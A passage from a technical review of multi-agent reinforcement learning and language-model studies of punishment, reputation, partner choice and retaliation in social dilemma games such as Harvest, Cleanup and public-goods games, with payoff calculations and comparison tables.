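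In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, a lone defector reports 4 and its victim, averaging 0, replies with $-4$. The defector's reward falls to 0 and the victim's rises to 4, so each agent does better by cooperating whatever the other does. Doubling all the rewards also doubles the correction.

Altmann and colleagues ran each method 20 times in the Prisoner's Dilemma, two versions of the Coin Game and a twelve-agent Harvest. With constant rewards, their method and an earlier one that exchanges fixed tokens of 1 point were the most cooperative in the Coin Game and Harvest, with the token method slightly ahead in Harvest. When rewards grew, shrank or fluctuated during training, their method sustained cooperation, apart from brief dips when rewards were close to zero. The token method usually deteriorated, sometimes to below the level of agents with no exchange, and LIO deteriorated in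 every game except the four-agent Coin Game.

Like APC's punishments, the exchange is hard-wired, and it depends on honest reports. A self-interested agent that could choose its reply would have reason to exaggerate its losses, and Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies could cause innocent agents to be penalised.

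## Punishment combined with reputation and choice of partners

In the games so far, agents punished because of something a designer had put into their rewards or code, such as envy, a bounty or a fixed rule. People may also punish because of what others will think of them or do later. Someone who takes a loss to punish a cheat may become known for it, and others may then cheat that person less or prefer to deal with them.

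### What a name for punishing could be worth

Offenders have reason to avoid a known punisher. In Harvest, they could spare the patches near the punisher and keep stripping patches elsewhere. The punisher could then eat most of the apples its fines had saved, so its share $s$ of them would be well above the equal one-fifth share assumed earlier.

A punisher might also attract partners, since an agent that gives up reward to punish cheaters is presumably less likely to cheat. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) cites research suggesting that people give third parties more credit for punishing than they give victims, because a victim who punishes may only want revenge.

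Neither benefit can arise unless other agents recognise the punisher, remember what it did (or can read a record of it), meet it again and treat it differently as a result. The punisher's algorithm must also link the better treatment to the earlier punishment. Suppose that an agent loses 3 points by punishing and receives the better treatment ten rounds later. At a discount factor of 0.9, each later point counts for 0.35 of a point now, so the better treatment must be worth at least 8.6 points to make up for the loss.

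Fehr and Gächter's students never met the same player twice, so they can't have been punishing to build a name.

### Punishers without a name

The gridworld studies easily meet the condition of repeated meetings, because a handful of agents share a small map for 1,000 steps. They meet the conditions of recognition and memory much less well. Perolat and colleagues' agents can't tell one another apart or remember what anyone did. In the berry game, an offender stays marked until another agent hits it, but the agent that fired gets no mark.

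Vinitsky and colleagues' agents are informed of every zap on the map, but they could not tell an agent that did all the enforcing from any other planter. *Gossip Agents* gives each agent its own reputation score, but this depends on how the agent treats the last apples in view, so it identifies offenders but not punishers.

Agents with inequity aversion or social value orientation respond to how much others earn, regardless of which agent earned it. Researchers who ran a later Cleanup experiment therefore expect that making agents anonymous would not change how these agents behave, though they didn't test this.

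### Being seen to clean

In that experiment, from *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), 120 people played Cleanup in groups of five, for seven episodes under each of two conditions. In the identifiable condition, every player had their own colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players were all lavender, and people saw only their own bar.

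The researchers also trained a population of 120 agents for each condition, with an intrinsic reward that resembles inequity aversion but compares cleaning instead of apples:

$$r_{\text{intrinsic}} = -\alpha\max(\bar{c} - c_{\text{self}}, 0) - \beta\max(c_{\text{self}} - \bar{c}, 0).$$

Here $c_{\text{self}}$ is a fading count of the steps on which the agent cleaned, and $\bar{c}$ is the group average. With $\alpha$ around 2.7 and $\beta$ around 0.18, being behind the average lowers an agent's reward about fifteen times as much as being ahead by the same amount. One more step of cleaning raises an agent's own count by 1 and the five-agent average by 0.2, so an agent that is well behind immediately gains about 2.2 points, more than the reward for an apple.

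| | Identifiable | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| People, steps spent cleaning per group | 396 | 337 |
| People, group score | 1,227 | 982 |
| Agents, steps spent cleaning per group | 422 | 299 |
| Agents, group score | 604 | 339 |

(People played longer episodes with different growth rates, so their scores can't be compared with the agents'.)

The agents' drop under anonymity is almost built in, because the researchers simulated anonymity by adding heavy noise to the cleaning counts that the intrinsic reward depends on. The researchers did not build in turn-taking, but both people and agents took turns at the river more when they were identifiable, and groups that took turns more earned more.

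Players could also fine one another. Among people, a fine took 4 points from the player who imposed it and 40 from the target. Among agents, it took the usual 1 and 50. The researchers didn't vary the fines because they wanted to study a kind of reputation that works without them, and they don't report how often players used them.

This leaves some doubt about why people cleaned more. Being identifiable makes people easier to fine as well as to judge, since a player who sees one short bar knows which colour to aim at. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their concern about what others thought of their cleaning at 4.0 in the identifiable condition and 1.8 in the anonymous one, but some of that concern may have been about fines.

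The agents' intrinsic reward gives them a reason to be seen cleaning but not to be seen punishing. A designer could easily add a similar term for punishing, but the motive to punish would then come from the designer again.

### A public record of who punished

Dasgupta and Musolesi asked whether the motive could come from the other agents instead. In their game, which has no map, five agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs over ten-round episodes. At the start of an episode, each agent either gets a random partner or chooses one after seeing everyone's reputation, and the chosen agent can't refuse. After every round, agents decide whether to punish.

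The experiments cover two kinds of punishment, separately and together. With direct punishment, the two partners judge each other. With third-party punishment, the simulation picks two uninvolved agents at random, and each judges one of the players.

An agent's reputation is a single public number that accumulates over its lifetime. Cooperating adds 1 and defecting subtracts 1. Punishing a defector adds 2, while punishing a cooperator subtracts 3. The number therefore also reflects how an agent has punished, which the gridworlds leave out.

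An agent that punishes loses 10 points, and its target loses 3. If the target is a defector, the punisher receives 7 points in the costly scheme, for a net loss of 3, and 12 in the paid scheme, for a net gain of 2. The paid scheme is therefore paid enforcement, like the bounty in the berry game, rather than costly punishment.

Under the costly scheme, agents stopped punishing and every population ended in defection, with or without partner choice. The share of punishments given to defectors rose to 100 per cent only because all the agents had become defectors.

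Dasgupta and Musolesi conclude that reputation and partner choice aren't enough to solve the second-order free-rider problem in populations of learning agents. That is probably too strong, because their agents had little chance of learning the value of a good reputation. Each agent has separate Q-networks for choosing partners, playing and punishing, and the punishing network's only input is what the two players did in the last game. Q-learning values a punishment by its immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next situation. Since the agent's own reputation isn't an input, that estimate doesn't change with how many others want the agent as a partner. The 3 points an agent loses by punishing therefore count in full, while the benefit of being chosen more often hardly counts.

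In trials where the punishing network could see reputations, populations drifted into defection. But these trials probably used the paid scheme, as the main results do, so we can't tell from them whether an agent that could see its own reputation would give up reward to improve it.

### Victims, bystanders or both

Under the paid scheme, all six combinations led to mostly cooperative populations. Dasgupta and Musolesi ran each one 20 times for 2,000 episodes.

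| Who can punish | Partners | Cooperation by the end | Path | Group reward by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other player | Random | Lowest | Mostly defection until about episode 350, then a rapid rise. Small cycles after episode 750 | Second highest |
| The other player | Chosen | Slightly higher, with about 10% still defecting | Similar, without the cycles | Highest |
| Third parties | Random | Higher | Early, rapid rise | In between |
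| Third parties | Chosen | Higher | Slightly slower than with random partners | In between |
| Both | Random | Highest | Fastest rise | Lowest |
| Both | Chosen | Highest | Slightly slower than with random partners | Lowest |

Under direct punishment, agents punished a lot in roughly the first 140 episodes, and they punished cooperators more often than agents in any other condition did, which discouraged cooperation. But being surrounded by defectors gave them many chances to learn that punishing defectors increased their reward. Once they had learned this, they punished only defectors, and cooperation rose steeply. By about episode 475, they were punishing less than any other population because few defectors remained. Those defectors then had less reason to change.

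Third-party punishers punished the right targets more often from the beginning, so cooperation rose sooner, but they never completely stopped punishing cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that defectors became rare before every agent had enough practice punishing them. This fits Köster and colleagues' explanation of the berry game, where a second taboo gave agents more offenders to practise punishing.

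These mistakes explain why the most cooperative groups weren't the richest. Under the paid scheme, the pair loses 1 point in total when a defector is punished and 13 when a cooperator is. When both kinds of punishment are available, agents have twice as many chances to punish a cooperator by mistake.

The comparison between direct and third-party punishment is somewhat confounded, because the networks that play the dilemma received reputations as input in the third-party conditions but not in the direct ones. The researchers chose the inputs that had worked best for each condition in earlier trials.

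Larger populations of up to 30 agents behaved in much the same way.

### Do agents prefer punishers?

By the end, agents chose cooperators as partners in nearly every case. They didn't prefer agents that punished over agents that didn't. Under direct punishment, however, they came to choose agents that had mostly punished defectors, and did so more than in any other condition. When both kinds of punishment were available, they chose agents that had punished defectors as third parties more often than agents that had done so as victims.

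The agents can't see why a reputation is high, so this doesn't show that they prefer good punishers as such. If two defectors punish each other in every round, each loses 1 point of reputation for defecting and gains 2 for punishing a defector. Its reputation therefore rises by 1 per round, as fast as that of a cooperator who never has to punish. A cooperator who punishes a defecting partner gains 3. An agent that picks the partner with the highest reputation will often pick a good punisher, whether or not it benefits from having one.

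Dasgupta and Musolesi also varied what the number records. When it recorded only punishment, populations cooperated more than the others for roughly the first 500 episodes but then fell behind. Under third-party punishment, recording only how agents played worked about as well in the end as recording both play and punishment. So information on how agents punish seems to help early on, but a partner's history of cooperating is more useful in the long run.

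When Dasgupta and Musolesi removed punishment and partner choice but let agents see reputations and past moves, all the agents defected.

### Ratings that neighbours learn to give

Dasgupta and Musolesi fixed the reputation rules in advance. Ren, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had agents learn how to rate one another. Their method, LR2, places 400 agents on a square grid, where each plays a two-player dilemma with its four neighbours at every step and then rates them. An agent's reputation $P$, between 0 and 1, is a running average of the ratings it receives. It trains on

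$$r = \beta\, r_{\text{game}} + P(1-\beta)\, r_{\text{game}}.$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, an agent with a perfect reputation keeps its whole game reward and one with a reputation of 0 keeps half. A low reputation therefore works like a fine for an agent that is earning points, but it reduces the losses of an agent that is losing them, so exploited cooperators lose more if they have a good reputation. For example, a cooperator that four defectors exploit for 0.33 points each loses 1.32 points if its reputation is perfect, but only 0.66 if it is 0.

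Raters learn much like the agents that give rewards in LIO, by seeing how a neighbour behaves after it has learned from the last ratings. A rater is meant to gain when a neighbour treats it better than the rater's neighbours do on average. The printed formula sums these differences over all the neighbours, which always gives zero, so the training presumably used them one neighbour at a time. Raters also lose a little for disagreeing with others who rate the same agent. A small weight on agreement worked best, and a large one could make cooperation worse.

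Ren and colleagues compared LR2 with agents that saw only past moves, and with agents that gave and saw ratings with no effect on rewards. In each game below, mutual cooperation gives 1 point and mutual defection 0. The figures are the shares of agents that cooperated after training.

| Game | Lone defector / lone cooperator | Past moves only | Ratings as information | LR2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
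| Prisoner's Dilemma, mild | 1.1 / −0.1 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, harder | 1.3 / −0.3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.7 / −0.3 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Ratings used only as information were enough in the mild dilemma, unlike in Dasgupta and Musolesi's test without punishment. This may be because agents on the grid keep the same neighbours throughout, so they meet again far more often.

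In the harder dilemma, cooperation needed ratings that changed rewards. Cooperation fell at first, while raters were still learning to give defectors low ratings. Later the surviving cooperators formed clusters, which spread. Defectors ended with average reputations below 0.1.

LR2 avoids the second-order free-rider problem because rating a neighbour down carries no penalty for the rater, and agents have no separate action for fining. Agents have an incentive to maintain their reputations only because the training formula multiplies part of each agent's reward by its reputation.

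### Language models choose a group

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether language models would choose a group that allows costly sanctions over one that doesn't. They adapted a 2006 experiment on people by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach. The models were not trained in the game. They received the rules, a record of their own last five rounds and anonymous results for everyone, so their willingness to punish came from their earlier training and the prompt.

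Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose a group and then decided how much of 20 tokens to contribute to that group's pot, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among the members. Members of the sanctioning group could then spend up to 20 further tokens on one another. A token spent on rewarding gave the target 1 token, and a token spent on punishing took 3 away. (The paper describes the further 20 tokens as belonging to the sanctioning group, but its average payoffs make sense only if everyone received them.)

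If all seven agents are in the same group, one that keeps its 20 tokens ends up with 15.4 more than if it had contributed them. If each of the other six spent one token punishing it, it would lose 18. One token each is therefore enough to deter free-riding when everyone takes part, but each agent would still save a token by leaving the punishment to the other five.

| Player | Average contribution | Rounds in the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward |
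|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2006 experiment | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100.0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

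Most figures are averages over five runs, but the researchers could afford only one run each for o1-preview and o3-mini at high reasoning.

OpenAI models trained to reason at length before answering contributed less than ordinary models. In o1-mini's groups, contributions eventually fell to zero, and its responses included the argument that keeping its tokens would maximise its own payoff. At its medium setting, o3-mini always joined the sanctioning group but contributed only moderately, so joining didn't guarantee cooperation.

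Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o joined the sanctioning group almost every time, but once there they nearly always rewarded instead of punishing. Rewards move tokens from one agent to another, whereas each punishment token destroys 4 tokens in total across the punisher and its target. People punished more often than they rewarded. The models' groups seldom needed deterrence, since none of the four ordinary models had any free-riders (agents contributing 5 tokens or fewer). It is therefore unclear whether these models would spend tokens to punish a determined free-rider.

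The experiment also gave the agents no reason to build a reputation for punishing, because it reshuffled their labels every round, so a good impression could last only until the round ended. Llama-3.3-70B's explanation for one full contribution was partly that it might "influence others' decisions regarding rewards and punishments" in the next stage of the same round.

The researchers ran these models between January and March 2025, and they are several generations older than those in *NormGym*.

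## Whether punishment escalates or settles

In some experiments, agents with a motive to punish almost stop fining others once offenders have learned to behave. In others, the fines continue throughout training and use up much of what the group earns.

"Escalation" could mean that agents zap more often as training goes on, that offenders lose more for each offence, that agents more often zap others that have done nothing wrong, or that agents retaliate against those that zapped them. These don't have to happen together. In the berry game of Köster and colleagues, zaps on marked offenders rose steeply after zaps on unmarked agents had become rare, so the agents were punishing both more often and more accurately.

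### Measuring escalation

The easiest kind of escalation to detect is more frequent punishment. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), for example, reports the total number of zaps in Cleanup and Harvest. But a total can also rise because agents meet more often or commit more offences, so the number of zaps per offence is more informative.

Total punishment can also fall for different reasons. Tang and colleagues' APC agent punished less over time both when its opponents learned to cooperate and when it was giving up on an opponent scripted to always defect.

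In most of these games, an agent can't make a single zap harsher because the designer has fixed its effect. An offender can still lose more if several agents punish the same offence. In *Emergence of cooperation under punishment* (2024), where Q-learning agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours, a defector loses a fixed amount for every neighbour that punishes it. Harshness is therefore best measured as the total loss per offence. Tang and colleagues' agents vary the size of their fines, but only by a fixed rule. These results don't show whether agents that could choose their own fines would gradually raise them.

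The share of zaps that hit innocent agents is a poor measure of accuracy because it also depends on how many agents are offenders. Suppose that agents zap 80 per cent of the offenders they meet and 2 per cent of the innocent. If half the group are offenders, about 2 per cent of all zaps hit an innocent agent. If only one agent in twenty is an offender, the figure rises to 32 per cent, although the agents are just as accurate. It is better to report the chance of being zapped separately for offenders and for everyone else.

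Measuring retaliation requires a log of who zapped whom and when. Researchers can then compare how often agent B zaps agent A just after A has zapped B with how often B does so when A hasn't. They can also check whether B becomes more likely to zap everyone, which would suggest that B is zapping whoever is nearby rather than retaliating. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) uses a simpler measure for language-model agents in a public-goods game, the correlation between the punishment an agent receives in one round and the punishment it deals out in the next.

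### Motives that run out and motives that don't

Agents learn to punish less often if punishing tends to be followed by less reward than predicted. This is why selfish agents usually stop using Hughes and colleagues' fining beam, even on free-riders, and why punishment died out in Dasgupta and Musolesi's costly scheme.

Agents therefore keep punishing only if some reward makes up for what they lose by doing so, and whether punishment escalates or settles depends largely on whether that reward disappears when the offences do. In the berry game it does disappear, because an enforcer can earn it only by hitting a marked agent. A correct hit gives the same reward as eating about four berries, so a chase is worthwhile only if it takes less time than eating them. As marked agents become rarer, they are further away on average, so chases take longer and enforcers go back to foraging.

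A timeout beam is different because the agent that fires it gains the target's share of the apples, an incentive that lasts as long as agents compete for food. Envy lasts too, because in Harvest one agent is often ahead even when all of them leave the last apples alone. The bonus for punishing in line with the group depends on the group's zaps, so more punishment can make still more punishment worthwhile.

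| What happened to the punishment | Where | What rewarded it |
|---|---|---|
| It died out, and everyone defected | Costly scheme, Dasgupta and Musolesi | Nothing |
| It faded as offences faded | Berry game, Köster and colleagues | A bounty for hitting marked offenders |
| It persisted at a heavy cost to the group | Harvest with an envious enforcer, Hughes and colleagues | Relief from envy |
| It relapsed into hitting the innocent | Some berry-game populations with one taboo, Köster and colleagues | The same bounty, though not for these hits |
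| It persisted with better aim | Frozen classifiers, Vinitsky and colleagues | A bonus for agreeing with the group |
| Group returns rose, then decayed, perhaps because the norm drifted | Classifiers that kept learning, Vinitsky and colleagues | The same bonus |
| It spread to every action | Two agents in the Coin Game, Tang and colleagues | A bonus for punishing |

In the 2020 version of the berry study, some populations with a single taboo learned to punish accurately but later went back to zapping unmarked agents in large numbers. These relapses are the most surprising of these results, because an agent that zaps an unmarked target loses reward and gains nothing. No population with two taboos relapsed.

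Köster and colleagues note that instabilities of this kind are common in deep reinforcement learning, and suggest that the second taboo may have helped the agents consolidate what they had learned. Another possibility is that successful punishment leaves few agents marked, so the networks get too few examples of the colour they are supposed to target to keep punishing well. Vinitsky and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the problems with their unfrozen classifiers.

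But a shortage of offenders can't be the whole explanation for the berry game. Late in training, populations with two taboos had fewer marked agents to practise on than those with one, but didn't relapse. This fits better with the idea that what they learned early on was less easily lost. One test of the shortage explanation would be to add a scripted offender to the one-taboo populations late in training and see whether the relapses stop.

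### When punishment depends on how others behave

Punishment can also come and go without forgetting. Wang, Song and colleagues (2023) study this in *Emergence of Punishment in Social Dilemma with Environmental Feedback*. They use an evolutionary model, in which a strategy becomes more common if it earns more than average, and individuals don't learn.

The model has two large populations. Members of the first play a one-off public-goods game with strangers, with the same payoffs as in Tang and colleagues' game ($n$ players, a contribution of $e$ and a multiplier of $r$). Members of the second don't play, but each watches one player and decides beforehand whether to be a punisher. If the player then fails to contribute, a punisher pays a fee $c$ to fine the player $f$.

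With only these rules, punishers would lose out to watchers that never pay the fee. Wang and colleagues add what they call environmental feedback, which means that a watcher's payoff also depends on how its player behaves. Let $\delta_C$ be how much more a punisher gets from this feedback than a non-punisher when the player cooperates, and $\delta_D$ the same difference when the player defects. If $x$ is the share of players that cooperate and $y$ the share of watchers that are punishers, then

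$$\dot{x} = x(1-x)\left(\frac{er}{n} - e + fy\right), \qquad \dot{y} = y(1-y)\big[\delta_C\, x + (\delta_D - c)(1-x)\big].$$

Under the first equation, cooperation spreads when enough watchers are punishers. With Tang and colleagues' numbers ($n = 5$, $e = 1$, $r = 3$ and a fine of 0.7), it spreads when the share of punishers is above 57 per cent and shrinks when it is below that. Under the second, punishers spread when their advantage, averaged over cooperating and defecting players, is positive.

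The outcome depends on the signs of $\delta_C$ and $\delta_D - c$.

| Punisher's advantage with a cooperator, $\delta_C$ | Punisher's advantage with a defector, $\delta_D - c$ | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | All players cooperate and all watchers are punishers |
| Zero | Positive | All players cooperate, and a large enough share of watchers are punishers |
| Positive | Negative | Either full cooperation with full punishment, or neither, depending on the start |
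| Negative | Positive | Cooperation and punishment rise and fall in endless cycles |
| Negative | Negative | Cooperation and punishment both disappear |

Wang and colleagues illustrate the cycles with $\delta_C = -0.2$ and $\delta_D - c = 0.2$, so that punishers do better than non-punishers when fewer than half the players cooperate and worse when more do. If punishers are common at first, cooperation spreads. Once most players cooperate, punishers do worse than non-punishers and become fewer. When their share drops too low to deter anyone, defection returns, which makes punishing worthwhile again. These cycles neither grow nor die down, so the size of the swings depends on where the populations started.

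If the signs are reversed ($\delta_C = 0.2$ and $\delta_D - c = -0.2$), punishers do better only when more than half the players already cooperate. A society with many cooperators and many punishers moves to full cooperation, while one with few of either ends up with no cooperation. If a society starts with many of one and few of the other, the outcome depends on which population changes faster. Increasing either $\delta_C$ or $\delta_D$ makes more starting points lead to cooperation.

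Full cooperation without any punishers is never stable in the model, whatever the feedback. So even when nobody defects and nobody pays a fee, there must be enough punishers in case a defector appears. With $\delta_C = 0$, the share of punishers stops changing when the last defector disappears. The relapses in the berry game suggest that a neural network may not preserve an unused skill so well.

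Wang and colleagues conclude that environmental feedback alone can lead to punishment. They note that punishers don't need to gain in absolute terms, since all the payoffs may be negative. But when $\delta_D > c$, a punisher that meets a defector does better than a non-punisher, so its punishment isn't costly in the sense used for the learning agents. Costly punishment survives only if $\delta_D < c$, $\delta_C > 0$ and the starting conditions are favourable. Watchers then lose by punishing defectors but gain from being punishers when their players cooperate. The modeller also chooses $\delta_C$ and $\delta_D$, as a designer chooses the size of a bounty.

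The cycling case may help explain why Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents went through small cycles late in training when they had random partners and punished each other directly. In their scheme with rewards for punishing, an agent gained 2 points for punishing a defector and lost 10 for punishing a cooperator. An agent that sometimes punished by mistake would therefore do well among defectors and badly among cooperators, the combination that produces cycles in the model. The same payoffs didn't produce cycles in the other conditions, though, so this can only be part of the explanation.

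Watchers in the model never punish cooperators, and players can't punish watchers back because watchers don't play. Wang and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold if people could punish cooperators. Earlier theoretical work suggests that such punishment can stop cooperation and punishment from developing together.

### The cost of a feud

In Harvest and Cleanup, the agent that fires a fining beam is also a player, and its target can fire back. If two agents fine each other once, each loses 1 point for firing and 50 for being hit. Ten such exchanges lose the pair

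$$10 \times 2 \times (1 + 50) = 1{,}020$$

points, or 1,020 apples. Only 20 of these points are fees. The feud would use up what about 27 small Harvest patches, like the one in the earlier example, yield if agents let them regrow.

Decisions that each look reasonable can produce a feud of this length. An agent that expects its attacker to keep firing gains by hitting back if, on average, every fifty shots prevent more than one further fine. The attacker can reason the same way about its next shot. The feud ends quickly if the fines deter further attacks, but otherwise both agents keep accepting a small loss for a chance to avoid a large one.

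With Perolat and colleagues' timeout beam, ten exchanges would keep each agent out of play for 250 steps. The pair would lose only time, and the other agents would gain from having less competition.

Possible retaliation also affects whether an agent should punish at all. If the target retaliates with probability $w$, the punisher's expected loss from issuing a fine rises from 1 point to $1 + 50w$, or 6 points when $w$ is 0.1. A punisher that gets an equal one-fifth share of the apples it saves must then save 30 apples to break even, instead of 5.

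Punishers can also learn easily from retaliation, because a return shot takes 50 points from them within a few steps, long before they can collect any apples that their fines saved. Selfish learners are therefore more likely to give up punishment after retaliation than to start a feud. Their targets also have little reason to retaliate, unless their algorithm can link a return shot to the fines it prevents.

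Envious agents are more likely to keep punishing each other, since a fined agent can relieve its envy by fining any other agent. Envy gives it no reason to single out the agent that fined it, so fines would spread through the group rather than pass back and forth between two agents, even though they could look like revenge.

### Who hits back at whom

In published gridworld studies, researchers have counted zaps and identified the kind of agent hit, but they don't appear to have followed pairs of agents from one zap to the next to see which ones retaliate. The effect of retaliation on learning agents in these games is therefore still a matter of argument.

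Hughes and colleagues, for example, don't measure whether enforcers leave one another alone for fear of retaliation. Their best-known Harvest result doesn't test this, since it needed only one envious agent. The four selfish agents it policed would have lost a point each time they fired back, and they had no envy that punishing could relieve.

The data needed to test for retaliation may already exist. In Vinitsky and colleagues' formal definition, the public record of each sanctioning opportunity includes which agent could fire, its possible target, and whether it fired. Anyone with those logs could check whether an agent zaps a neighbour more often when that neighbour has recently zapped it.

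Several other designs leave little or no room for retaliation:

- In the versions of Cleanup and Harvest used by *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning*, a zap sends its target to a random spawning point, which is often far from the agent that fired.
- In the berry game, an offender that hits back at an unmarked enforcer loses 20 points and receives no bounty.
- In APC, the network that detects offences trains on the game's own rewards, without the fines, so a fine never counts as an offence.
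- In Dasgupta and Musolesi's main experiments, the network that decides whether to punish sees only how the players acted in the last game, so an agent can't tell that its partner has just punished it.
- In *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, only cooperators can punish, so defectors have no means of hitting back.

Some of these features usefully simplify the problem, for example by making it easier to see whether punishment teaches agents to cooperate. They may also make punishment look more stable in these experiments than it would if targets could respond.

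### When people can hit back

In the 2008 paper *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Good Games*, Nikos Nikiforakis let human players pay to punish those who had just punished them. Players retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish free-riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups without punishment.

If agents with the fining beam retaliated as often, a punisher would lose an expected 13.5 points per fine. If it got a fifth of the saved apples, it would have to save about 68 to make up for that loss. So a moderate rate of retaliation could discourage punishment, even without long feuds.

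People also punish those who have behaved well. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran public-goods experiments with 16 groups of participants around the world. In some places, people punished almost only low contributors, while in others they punished high contributors just as much. Where this antisocial punishment was strong enough, the option to punish no longer increased cooperation. Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law.

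Evolutionary models give a similar result. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017), a review of such models, describes a public-goods game in which players can opt out. When the model allowed antisocial punishment, cooperation was about as likely as it was without punishment.

In *Winners Don't Punish*, another 2008 study, Anna Dreber, David Rand, Drew Fudenberg and Martin Nowak had participants play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which they could pay to punish their partner. The option increased cooperation but not average earnings, and the players who earned most tended not to punish. This doesn't prove that punishing lowered players' earnings, because those with uncooperative partners would earn less and have more reason to punish. But if people or agents copied the highest earners, punishment would become rarer either way.

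Language models can punish cooperators without taking revenge, according to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. In its public-goods game, agents that contributed more tended to receive more punishment, and the option to punish slightly reduced contributions. Antisocial punishment in people can be understood as retaliation, according to the paper, but in the models the correlation between punishment received in one round and punishment given in the next was close to zero, ranging from $-0.13$ to $+0.12$ across model sizes.
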